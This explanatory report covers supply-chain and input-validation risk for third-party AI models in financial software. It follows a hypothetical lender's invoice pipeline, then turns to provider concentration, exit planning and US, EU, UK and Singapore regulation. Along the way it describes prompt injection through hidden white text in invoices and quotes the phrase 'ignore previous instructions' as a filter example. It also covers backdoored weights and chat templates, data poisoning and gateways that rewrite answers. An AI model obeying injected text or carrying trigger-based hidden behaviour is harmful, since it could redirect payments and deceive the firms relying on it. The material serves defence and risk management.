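# Input validation and supply-chain security for third-party AI models and APIs in financial software

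## What a financial firm takes in when it uses an outside AI model

Banks, insurers, lenders and payment firms use AI models to read documents, answer customers, assess credit applications and look for fraud. Many of these are third-party models, meaning that another organisation trained them. A firm can send requests through an API (a programming interface) to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. Or it can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, and run the model on its own machines. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. The usual place to find one is a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that offers models and datasets.

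A financial firm that uses an outside AI model also takes in software packages, configuration files, network services and other people's documents, from organisations that may not know of each other. Together, these make up the AI supply chain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's NCSC published in March 2026 with the cyber agencies of seven other countries, divides the chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Supply-chain security means checking those components and the organisations behind them. Input validation is the narrower task of checking data against explicit rules before a model receives it.

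*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, points out that a model's output in finance often triggers further automated steps, such as blocking a transaction or approving credit, with few chances for a person to intervene. A small early error can therefore grow into a large and lasting one.

A hypothetical lender pays 2,000 supplier invoices a month. Its software reads the emailed invoices, sends their text to a hosted language model, matches each invoice to past records with an open-weight model, and proposes payments. The lender's developers wrote the application that connects these steps, but almost everything else in the software came from outside the firm.

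### One invoice, from email to proposed payment

An email arrives from Ashdown Cleaning, a regular supplier, with a PDF invoice for $4,850, payable to a bank account ending in 6620. The PDF is the first outside component, and whoever wrote it controls every character, including text a human reader would not see, such as white text on a white page.

The application extracts the text with a software package that volunteers maintain. A bug in that package could drop a decimal point or merge two columns of figures. An attacker who got hostile code into a new release could do much more harm, because the code would run inside the lender's network with the same access as the application. In 2024, according to New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies, people who installed a compromised AI library also installed malware that mined cryptocurrency.

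The application next assembles a prompt, the text that the language model will receive. The prompt contains the lender's instructions (find the supplier, the amount, the due date and the account), the text of the invoice, and a document retrieved from the lender's own files, here Ashdown's contract. These files are stored on the lender's server, but outsiders wrote many of them. If someone got a forged letter about new bank details filed under Ashdown's name, the software could retrieve it months later when processing an invoice.

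The prompt then goes to a gateway, also called a router, which is software or a service that forwards requests from an application to one or more model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that developers use gateways to manage access keys, cut costs, switch between models and fall back on a second model when the first fails. A gateway ends the encrypted connection from the application and opens a separate one to the provider, so the whole exchange exists inside it as readable text. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how a dishonest operator could copy credentials out of the requests or rewrite an answer on its way back. The operator could replace 6620 with an account of its own, and the application could not tell from the answer alone that the provider had sent something else. If the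 lender runs the gateway itself, it no longer depends on an outside operator but still relies on the people who wrote the gateway's code.

The lender sends its requests to the provider's endpoint, the network address at which the model accepts them. The provider controls the weights, the machines and usually a set of hidden instructions that it adds to every request, and the lender sees none of these. The *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks compiled by members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), includes the case in which a provider changes the model or its hidden instructions without telling customers, so that the same input starts to produce different output. For example, the model could read 03/04 as 3 April one week and as 4 March the next, making a batch of invoices look overdue. The provider can also have an outage, which would stop the model from reading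 any invoices. Very long documents can use up the lender's usage allowance or run up its bill, which FINOS calls "denial of wallet".

This time the answer comes back intact, with Ashdown Cleaning, 4850.00, the due date and the account ending in 6620. The application then uses the open-weight model, which runs on the lender's own server, to match the invoice to a supplier record. The model turns the invoice into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for related texts. The new invoice's embedding is 0.07 from that of Ashdown's invoice last month and 0.38 from that of the next nearest record, so the application attaches Ashdown's supplier number and purchase order.

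That second model came from a hub as a bundle of files. Besides the weights, the bundle includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and a configuration file, which records how the model is built and how to run it. Some models also come with loading code, which runs when the server opens the model. Models made for conversation also include a chat template, a small program that puts each exchange in the format the model learned in training. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that this template runs on every call, although most users take it for plain formatting.

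A firm can easily be wrong about who controls this bundle. Large developers usually release their models at full size, and Fogel and colleagues found that the ecosystem relies heavily on community members to make the compressed versions that people run. A firm that believes it depends on a well-known laboratory may therefore depend on a pseudonymous account. Someone who altered the weights could make the model place a shell company's invoices close to Ashdown's record. A mismatched tokenizer would make the matching worse without any obvious failure. Hostile loading code could do anything the server's account is allowed to do.

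Finally, the application adds a proposal to the payment queue to pay $4,850 to Ashdown Cleaning, at the account ending in 6620. This step introduces no new outside component, but every earlier one could have affected the proposal. The FINOS catalogue of attacks includes payment redirection, in which someone changes the beneficiary's details so that a legitimate payment goes to the wrong account.

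Security engineers use the term trust boundary for a point where data or code passes from one party's control into another's. The invoice crosses one when the email arrives, another at the gateway and a third at the provider, and the answer crosses the last two again on its way back. The packages and the downloaded model crossed theirs months earlier, when a developer installed them, and those crossings are easy to forget because nothing visible happens at them when an invoice comes in. How much a failed boundary matters depends on what the software behind it can do, and the lender's software can write to a payment queue. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database.

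### Instructions and data in one stream of text

A web form that asks for an American bank routing number can reject anything other than nine digits. The database behind the form can be protected by a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and treats whatever the user typed as a value, so the database stores a command typed into the field instead of running it.

A language model has no such division. The tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), "tokenization" becomes "token" and "ization". The model then calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. The lender's instructions and Ashdown's invoice are both part of the same sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the invoice to label it as data, but the markers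 are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to treat the marked text as data, but it does not provide the guarantee that the database does.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the firm's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling it to approve the application. An attacker might similarly hide "corrected" bank details in white text on an invoice.

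Hostile instructions in an invoice are harder to detect than bad input in a form field because honest invoices have no fixed format. Genuine suppliers change banks and write instructions such as "quote reference 3107" or "pay by the 30th", and no rule about length or permitted characters will separate these from hostile ones. A filter could search for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but David C warns that attackers can reword their instructions endlessly. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries dealt with SQL injection, and he puts more weight on fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do.

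That is a reason to validate the model's answer as well as the input. Software can check parts of an invoice, such as the file type, the size and the sender's address. It can check even more of the model's answer, including whether an amount is a number and whether an account matches the supplier's record.

### Three activities that share the word "validation"

The U.S. Treasury, which issued a lexicon of AI terms in February 2026, says inconsistent vocabulary has made AI in finance harder to govern. For example, software engineers and bank risk departments use "validation" for different tasks.

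The lender validates the hosted model's input and output on every invoice. Input validation happens before the model receives anything. The software might confirm that the attachment is a PDF of reasonable size from an address on file, and compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page. Output validation checks the model's answer against explicit rules and independent records before software acts on it. In this case, the software looks up Ashdown's account in the supplier database and stops the proposal if the last four digits are not 6620.

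In finance, model validation means an independent review of whether a model is fit for its purpose. At the lender, someone who did not build the system might run 1,000 old invoices through it, count the errors and decide whether the rate is acceptable, then repeat the test every year or after a major change. US bank regulators revised their guidance on this work in April 2026, as the FDIC announced in *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026). The consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that the new text excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text, but still applies to other AI models. At a bank within its scope, the guidance would then cover the matching model but not the hosted one.

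A good result in one of these activities is weak evidence of a good result in the others. Suppose the hosted model reads 995 of the 1,000 old invoices correctly. None of the 1,000 contained hidden instructions, so the test doesn't show how the model will handle an invoice that does.

### Four kinds of harm

Malicious code does its damage when a computer installs a package or opens a file, regardless of what the model later outputs. It often comes in pickle files, a Python format that many people use to store model weights and that can run code when a program loads it. If the lender's matching model had come as a malicious pickle file, the attack would have run when the lender loaded it, before the first invoice arrived.

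A tampered model can cause harm without running any hostile code. Its weights load and its calculations run normally, but it gives wrong answers that serve an attacker's purpose. The change may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model performs well in every test that lacks the trigger. An attacker can edit the weights directly or use data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The same file can also contain hostile code, since attackers have found ways to hide malware among the weights.

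An attacker can manipulate input without access to the lender's suppliers. The hidden line in the PDF works even if every package and weight is exactly as its maker published it. This makes manipulated input the easiest of the four to attempt, because anyone with an email address can send an invoice.

The service often becomes unavailable or changes without any attacker involved. Providers have outages, retire models and update them. A provider or gateway might also serve a different model from the one the customer requested, perhaps a cheaper one, which is called model substitution. A gateway that rewrites answers also changes the service the lender chose.

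Any of these can expose confidential data. Malicious code can copy files, injected text can make a model reveal other parts of its prompt, and a gateway operator can read the traffic that passes through the gateway.

The harms need separate controls because a check built for one usually misses the others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) states a strict version of this as a theorem that a control at one layer of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem depends on how Chu defines the layers, and real systems are messier, but it fits the lender's case well enough. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. By comparing hashes, the lender can confirm that its copy of the matching model is the one the publisher released. But the hashes will also match if the publisher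 planted the backdoor, and comparing them cannot detect a forged invoice.

| Harm | How it could reach the lender | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | A model file or a package update runs an attacker's program on the lender's server | File formats that hold only weights; scanning and first loading on an isolated machine; approved package versions with matching hashes |
| Tampered model | Invoices with a certain phrase match the wrong supplier | Hash checks against the original developer's release; tests for hidden behaviour; an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in the system |
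| Manipulated input | Hidden text in a PDF supplies a new bank account | Input validation; strict limits on what the model can trigger; output validation against the supplier's record |
| Loss or change of the service | The provider has an outage or updates the model overnight, or a gateway alters an answer | Fixed model versions; regular test invoices with known answers; output validation; an exit plan, a documented and tested way to stop using a supplier without interrupting an important service |

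## Judging how far to depend on one model provider

When the lender's model provider has an outage, the invoice reader stops working. The damage depends on how long the outage lasts and whether alternative products are also down. A firm can work out much of this before it signs a contract.

### How concentrated the market is

Britain has unusually detailed figures. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Most of its detailed findings come from the 105 firms, out of 196 respondents, that completed the full survey. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, so part of any rise between the two surveys may come from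 who answered.

Wraight (2026) noted in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as high-materiality, meaning most important to the business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Only about 7% of all systems had that rating, and ten firms reported 62% of them, so the 53% describes a small group of systems at mostly large firms. Still, the figures imply that almost one in ten third-party systems was high-materiality, nearly twice the rate among other systems.

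Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of cloud relationships, and the three largest model API suppliers for 54% of model API relationships. The closest comparable figures in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) were 73% and 44%. These percentages are based on the number of relationships, so a provider that handles a million of a firm's requests a month counts the same as one that handles ten. Firms considered many of their cloud relationships both highly critical and difficult to replace, but Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested exit plans.

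OpenAI is the most common model provider among financial firms worldwide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms, of which 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The answers date from between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), and the shares have probably changed since. Evident, a company that tracks AI at banks, found that OpenAI's share of the largest banks' disclosed AI uses fell from roughly half to about a third by the end of 2025, as reported in Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*.

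The Cambridge percentages add up to far more than 100, so many firms use several developers' models. These firms may still depend on each provider. For example, a bank may run its chatbot on one model and its document search on another, and neither model may be able to do the other's job.

*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, treats the ability to switch providers as central. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications, and considers chips the most concentrated layer. The large technology companies sell several layers together, so a firm that changes its model may still depend on the same cloud provider. In the Board's view, the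 danger arises when a failure would do serious harm, there are few suppliers and a firm can't easily replace the one it uses. A concentrated market need not be a serious problem for a firm that can switch in an hour. But the Board found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth, so a firm has to assess for itself how easily it could switch.

Depending on one provider can also be expensive, even without an outage. Moody's, the credit rating agency, warns that a few dominant suppliers could gain power over the prices banks pay, Eastern Eye reports. Moody's adds that banks know how to negotiate technology contracts, and that they could use open-source models or several providers.

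### Finding the model underneath a vendor's product

The lender can list its suppliers from its payment records, but that list leaves out the suppliers' suppliers, which the Financial Stability Board calls nth parties. Two vendors with separate contracts may send their customers' text to the same model, and many firms would not know. In the British survey, 77% of respondents reported deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% reported the same for systems they had bought.

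To find out, the lender first lists every product that uses AI, including features that vendors have added to its existing software. It then asks each vendor which model the product uses, whose cloud that model runs on, and what the vendor would switch to if the model became unavailable. The answers might look like this.

| Product | Supplier | Model underneath | Where the model runs | Effect of losing it for a day |
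|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Provider A | Provider A's | Cloud X | Staff type in the invoices |
| Customer chat | Vendor 1 | Provider A's | Cloud X | Longer telephone queues |
| Fraud-alert summaries | Vendor 2 | Provider A's | Cloud Y | Analysts read the full alerts |
| Complaint replies | Vendor 3 | Provider B's | Cloud X | Replies go out late |
| Supplier matching | None (downloaded) | Open-weight | The lender's server | Staff match invoices by hand |

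Three of the lender's five products use Provider A's models, so the lender would lose all three at once if A withdrew them. The contracts don't show this dependence, because each product comes from a different supplier. The manual procedures would also need the same staff, who would have to type in invoices and answer the extra telephone calls. Adding up the last column row by row doesn't account for this overlap.

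The map also affects the choice of a second provider. Provider B's models run on Cloud X, as the invoice reader does, so a failure there would stop both the invoice reader and its obvious substitute.

Some vendors will decline to answer, or will name a model and change it later. The lender can check by recording when each product fails. If Vendor 2's summaries stop within minutes of a Provider A outage on three separate occasions, they probably depend on Provider A. This method cannot identify a model until that model has had an outage.

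### What a second provider adds

Availability is the fraction of time a service works. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a provider with 99.5% availability is down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year.

If the lender adds a second provider with the same availability, and the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at once is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. That comes to about 13 minutes a year.

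Outages at real providers are not independent. The providers may share a cloud, or the customers of a failed provider may all move to the other one and overload it. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, that cause alone takes both down together for 4.38 hours a year. Their separate faults also coincide for about 11 minutes, which brings the total to about 4.6 hours. That is roughly 20 times the total for independent providers, but only about a tenth of the lender's downtime with a single provider.

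Almost all of the remaining downtime comes from the shared cause. A third provider on the same cloud could remove most of the 11 minutes but none of the 4.38 hours, so the lender would do better to find a second provider that runs somewhere else. A single gateway that handles all requests and is down 0.1% of the time would also add about 8.8 hours of downtime a year, however many providers the lender uses.

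Whether any of this is worth paying for depends on how long the work can wait. Most of the lender's invoices are due in 30 days, so a two-hour outage only delays a batch. A card company has a few seconds to check a payment for fraud while the customer stands at the till. The length of each outage also matters, and the annual total doesn't show it. A total of 43.8 hours could be 88 interruptions of half an hour or a single one of almost two days.

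### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

These sums assume that a provider's failures are technical and fairly short. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 12 June 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models.

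The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Even a US lender whose staff were all US citizens lost access. Anthropic's other models kept working. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it argued that the weakness was too narrow to justify a recall. By the end of June the Commerce Department had authorised release to certain trusted partners, and it then lifted the controls altogether. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

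Nineteen days without a model is 456 hours, more than ten times the 43.8 hours calculated earlier. That alone cuts the year's availability to 346 ÷ 365, or 94.8%. One such withdrawal every ten years would add an average of 45.6 hours of downtime a year, slightly more than all of the provider's ordinary outages.

One case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen, but there are reasons to think it could happen again. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Although this limited a new release rather than removing a model already in use, it means that government policy could disrupt several American providers at once, even if they share no equipment. Critics with quite different politics have described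 the policy as a form of licensing. The progressive Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) wrote of "a licensing system in disguise".

### Fallbacks and what they cost

In June 2026 the quickest fallback for many customers was an older Anthropic model. Switching to one needs no new contract and little new code, but it doesn't help when the whole provider is down, and the older model may not be good enough. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a first-hand account of a software development workflow that stopped completely because the older Claude models were much less accurate at it.

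A second provider covers both kinds of failure but takes more work. The lender has to review another company, negotiate another contract and send confidential invoices to one more place. It also has to make the second model work. Suppose the first model reads 995 of the lender's 1,000 old invoices correctly, and the second, given the same prompt, reads 960, because it treats credit notes differently and sometimes reverses the day and the month. At 2,000 invoices a month, that is 80 errors instead of 10. The lender can reuse the old invoices and their correct answers to test the second model, but its developers have to write a new prompt, find the model's recurring mistakes and write tests for them, and then keep two prompts up to date.

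Software can make the switch itself easier. In September 2026 British regulators published papers on the use of advanced AI in cyber defence, and Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) highlights their advice that a layer coordinating several tools can reduce early dependence on one model or vendor. The lender's gateway could be such a layer. It would send the request to a different address, but it would not fix the credit notes. The Financial Stability Board also warns that too many providers can make a firm's systems hard to manage, so there is a limit to how many a firm should use.

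An open-weight fallback runs on machines the lender controls, so the model provider cannot switch it off. The cost is mostly computing power and staff who know how to run it. At an assumed $4 an hour, renting a server all year costs about $35,000, while renting it only for a 19-day emergency costs about $1,800. The cheaper plan depends on finding a server when many other firms want one. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* list capacity constraints among the risks that industry members identified. The lender should download, check and test the weights before an emergency occurs.

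The last fallback is for staff to read the invoices and type in the details themselves, which does not depend on any model being available. About 1,250 invoices would arrive in 19 days. At six minutes each, they would take 125 hours and cost $5,000 at $40 an hour. June's withdrawal covered 12 full working days, so one and a half people could have done the work. A firm with a hundred times as many invoices would need about 140 people at short notice, so it could not realistically rely on this fallback.

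The lender, then, can probably handle a long withdrawal with a manual procedure, so a second provider is a convenience, but the large firm needs a working second model. Manual procedures also become less reliable as experienced staff leave and their replacements never learn them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that financial firms worried more than regulators did about this "collective forgetting" and the loss of human oversight.

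### Chinese open-weight models

A firm looking for an open-weight fallback will soon come across Chinese models. In a public ranking of language models that the Financial Stability Board viewed in July 2025, six of the top 25 had open-source licences, and three of the four companies that made those six were Chinese. The Board singled out DeepSeek's R1 as a capable, cheaper model that could lower barriers to entry and reduce concentration.

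Cost is the first argument for downloadable models, but control may be the better one after June 2026. A downloaded model needs no connection to its developer, so the lender's invoices stay on the lender's server, and neither the developer nor a government can disable the copy remotely. Sending invoices to a model hosted by a Chinese company is a different decision, because the text then leaves the firm.

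The case against Chinese models is mainly about security. Running a model in isolation addresses the concern about data leaving the firm, but the weights could still contain hidden behaviour that affects what the model writes or decides. This risk is more serious for a model that writes software than for one that copies an amount from an invoice. Developers in any country could plant such behaviour, so a firm should test for it wherever the model came from. Chinese models also carry a political risk. The US government cited national security when it restricted two American models in June 2026, and it could do the same to Chinese ones, which might force a firm to remove a model that works well.

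Removal would be slow mainly for a model that a firm had customised and built into many products. A fallback model that reads invoices for a few weeks and has a tested replacement could be removed quickly. The lender could reasonably keep a Chinese model in that role, while a large bank planning to build many products on one model would have good reason to pay more for an American or European one. Both should also check the "model underneath" column of their maps, since a vendor may already have chosen a model for them without saying so.

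### Testing an exit plan

Some financial firms have a legal duty to keep an exit plan. Until a firm tests its plan, it can only predict how its software and people will behave. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes examples published by the FCA of firms that had built products around a single model without a viable alternative. One of them had to redesign its product when the model became unavailable. A different firm had designed its service from the start to avoid relying on one provider.

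To test its fallback properly, a firm has to cut off the provider. The lender, for example, could block the provider's address on its own network on an ordinary working day and keep it blocked until 200 real invoices had gone through by the other route. It would set the pass marks in advance, such as the fallback starting within two hours, no more than 10 errors per 1,000 invoices and no late payments. The staff who would be on duty in an emergency should carry out the switch, without help from the engineers who wrote the plan. Talking through the steps in a managers' meeting is useful preparation, but it would not reveal problems such as an expired password.

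The first test will often fail. The access key for the second provider may have expired, and replacing it may take three hours. Or the new account may allow only 20 invoices an hour, which is enough on a quiet day, but the 400 that arrive in a day at the end of the month would take 20 hours to process. The lender would renew the key, negotiate a higher limit and run the test again.

Failed switches also increase expected downtime. With two independent providers, the lender expected 13 minutes of downtime a year. If the switch to the second provider works only four times out of five, and the lender otherwise has to wait for the first to recover, expected downtime rises to about 8.9 hours a year. In that case, testing the existing fallback is worth far more than buying another one.

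A short test shows that the switch works, but not that the lender could carry on for 19 days. To check this, the lender could run the manual procedure for a whole day at the end of a month, when 400 invoices would take 40 hours of typing, and see who is available to do it. To leave a provider for good, the lender must also retrieve its records, move any customised model or rebuild it elsewhere, and confirm that the provider has deleted the invoices it held.

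Test results go out of date when a vendor moves to another cloud, a provider replaces a model, or the lender changes its own system. For example, if the lender's developers improve the main prompt in May but forget to update the copy that the fallback uses, April's test results no longer apply to the system.

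## Due diligence, contracts and what financial supervisors require

American, European, British and Singaporean authorities all hold a regulated firm responsible for work it hands to a supplier. If a bank's invoice reader sends money to the wrong account, the bank has to put it right, even if another company trained the model. The authorities differ mainly in whether a firm may sign a contract that lacks some protection and whether anyone supervises the supplier directly.

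### The United States

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter under which American banks had reviewed their models. The agencies behind the new guidance expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They still regard validating a vendor's model as sound practice. The vendor may keep its code and training data secret, but the bank or an outside reviewer should learn what it can about the model's design and compare its output with actual outcomes.

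SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and also agentic AI, which can act with little supervision. A bank that uses either must still operate safely and obey consumer-protection law, and it still has the 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* to consider. That guidance, from the Federal Reserve and other agencies, covers every stage from planning and due diligence to termination and has no exception for AI.

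The agencies plan to replace that guidance too. Under their proposal of 11 September 2026, a bank would rank a supplier by how much harm it could do and how likely that is, instead of asking whether the activity is "critical". The agencies would also accept that some risks will remain because a bank lacks the leverage to negotiate them away, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf. The deadline for comments is now 16 December, a month later than planned, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still applied in early December.

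On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in SR 26-2 with a framework for examiners on what it calls "super intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements, but it shows what examiners may ask about. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) highlights cases where an existing vendor adds AI features or changes the underlying model while the contract stays the same.

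In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The FDIC has issued a separate request about how it examines banks' IT (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

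By June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking individual banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to describe their vendors, subcontractors, "kill switches" and contingency plans, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, the questions also covered Chinese-developed models and how banks limit, audit and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank will struggle to answer these questions if it doesn't know which model a vendor's product uses.

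The Bank Service Company Act lets the agencies examine some suppliers directly, but it is unclear which AI companies it covers. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), four trade groups propose that the agencies collect reports of vendors that refuse reasonable requests and use those reports when deciding whom to examine. The proposal followed a roundtable of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators.

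If the example lender has no banking licence, none of this guidance applies to it directly, but any bank it works with will probably ask for much the same evidence.

### The European Union

In the European Union, much of this is binding law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025, and a hosted model will normally count as one of the technology services it covers. Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for such services and to mark those that support a critical or important function. For those contracts, the register must also list the subcontractors the service depends on. A bank that relied on Vendor 2 for an important part of its fraud checks would therefore have to find out about Provider A.

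Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires every contract to cover where the supplier processes data, how the firm gets its data back, what help it receives in an incident and how it can end the contract. For a critical or important function, the firm also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, warning of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a transition period when the contract ends. The firm must also have an exit strategy for these functions and test it.

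An American bank that can't get a supplier to grant audit rights can document the missing right and sign anyway. A European bank can't do that for a critical function, so it has to find another supplier or buy the same model through a cloud company that accepts the terms. Some participants in the Consumer Bankers Association roundtable thought DORA was too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors. They preferred the American approach because it lets a bank go ahead with incomplete information. That is an advantage for low-risk uses, but it also gives a dominant supplier less reason to accept a bank's terms.

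DORA also allows the European supervisory authorities to designate critical technology suppliers, inspect them and penalise those that do not cooperate. Their first list, in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Khaleej Times reports that supervisors have also been asking euro-zone banks to map the AI they use through outside providers and to make sure they can switch it off and restart it in a controlled way.

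The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what the system does. It classes scoring individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk, but not fraud detection. A high-risk system needs risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The invoice reader would fall outside them. However, a bank that turned a general-purpose model into a credit scorer could take on the provider's duties as well as the user's. The bank should establish whether it would be a provider before it signs the contract, because it would then need technical information that only the model's developer has.

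### The United Kingdom and Singapore

Britain brought AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle under direct supervision in July 2026 as "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan and the Mansion House agenda 2026* (2026) dates the designations to 10 July, while Freshfields (2026) gives 13 July as the start date. These are the first companies outside financial services that the regulators have supervised.

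It is unclear whether companies that only develop models will also be designated. Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by year-end, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which two industry figures drew up, calls for an assessment of "critical AI and cloud providers". techUK takes this to cover at least AI-enabled cloud services, and possibly the developers of the most advanced models later. For now, when a British firm uses a model through AWS, AWS is supervised for running the machines, but the company that changes the model may not be supervised.

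The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. They apply existing rules to AI that a firm builds, buys or receives inside another product, and create no new ones, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains. Some firms had relied on vendors' assurances without challenging or testing them, and others had deployed AI before deciding who was accountable for it. National Law Review notes that adding governance afterwards left gaps.

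Singapore has the most practical document of the four jurisdictions. Its central bank led Project MindForge, in which 24 financial, technology and consulting organisations wrote a handbook on managing AI risk. Vendors often refuse to disclose how they trained a model, and most firms have no agreed way to respond. According to Fintech News Singapore, the handbook's solution is a standard disclosure form, a list of substitutes the firm will accept for missing answers, and a set process for approving products when the disclosure is incomplete.

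### Ranking each use by its consequences

None of these authorities expects the same review for every product, so due diligence starts with ranking products by risk. The OCC suggests considering the possible consequences, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people watch it, with less weight on its technical sophistication. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

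Ranking vendors by the harm their errors could cause can produce a different order from ranking them by the harm of an outage. Losing Vendor 2's fraud-alert summaries for a day would do the lender little harm. But if a summary leaves out the suspicious detail, an analyst may close a real fraud case and never learn of the mistake. Vendor 2's product therefore needs a much fuller review than its place in the outage plan would suggest.

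The time it takes to notice an error also matters. Suppose the lender pays 2,000 invoices a month averaging $5,000 each, for a total of $10 million a month, or about $500,000 each working day. If it compares payments with suppliers' statements only at the end of the month, a systematic error could affect up to $10 million before anyone notices. Daily comparisons would reduce that to about $500,000, so the lender could justify a lighter review of the same model.

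Some suppliers don't sell AI but use it to deliver their services. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* recommends asking whether AI is incidental or core to the service. It also warns about suppliers that use AI both to do the work and to check it, because the customer can no longer treat those checks as independent. A firm should rank a supplier again when the supplier changes how it uses AI.

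### Asking for evidence

MindForge's disclosure form, the AI Card, covers the model's description, intended use, technical limits and training data, and how the firm can monitor it. The lender would also ask which exact version of the model will read the invoices, how long the provider keeps them, who can see them and what happened in the provider's last serious incident.

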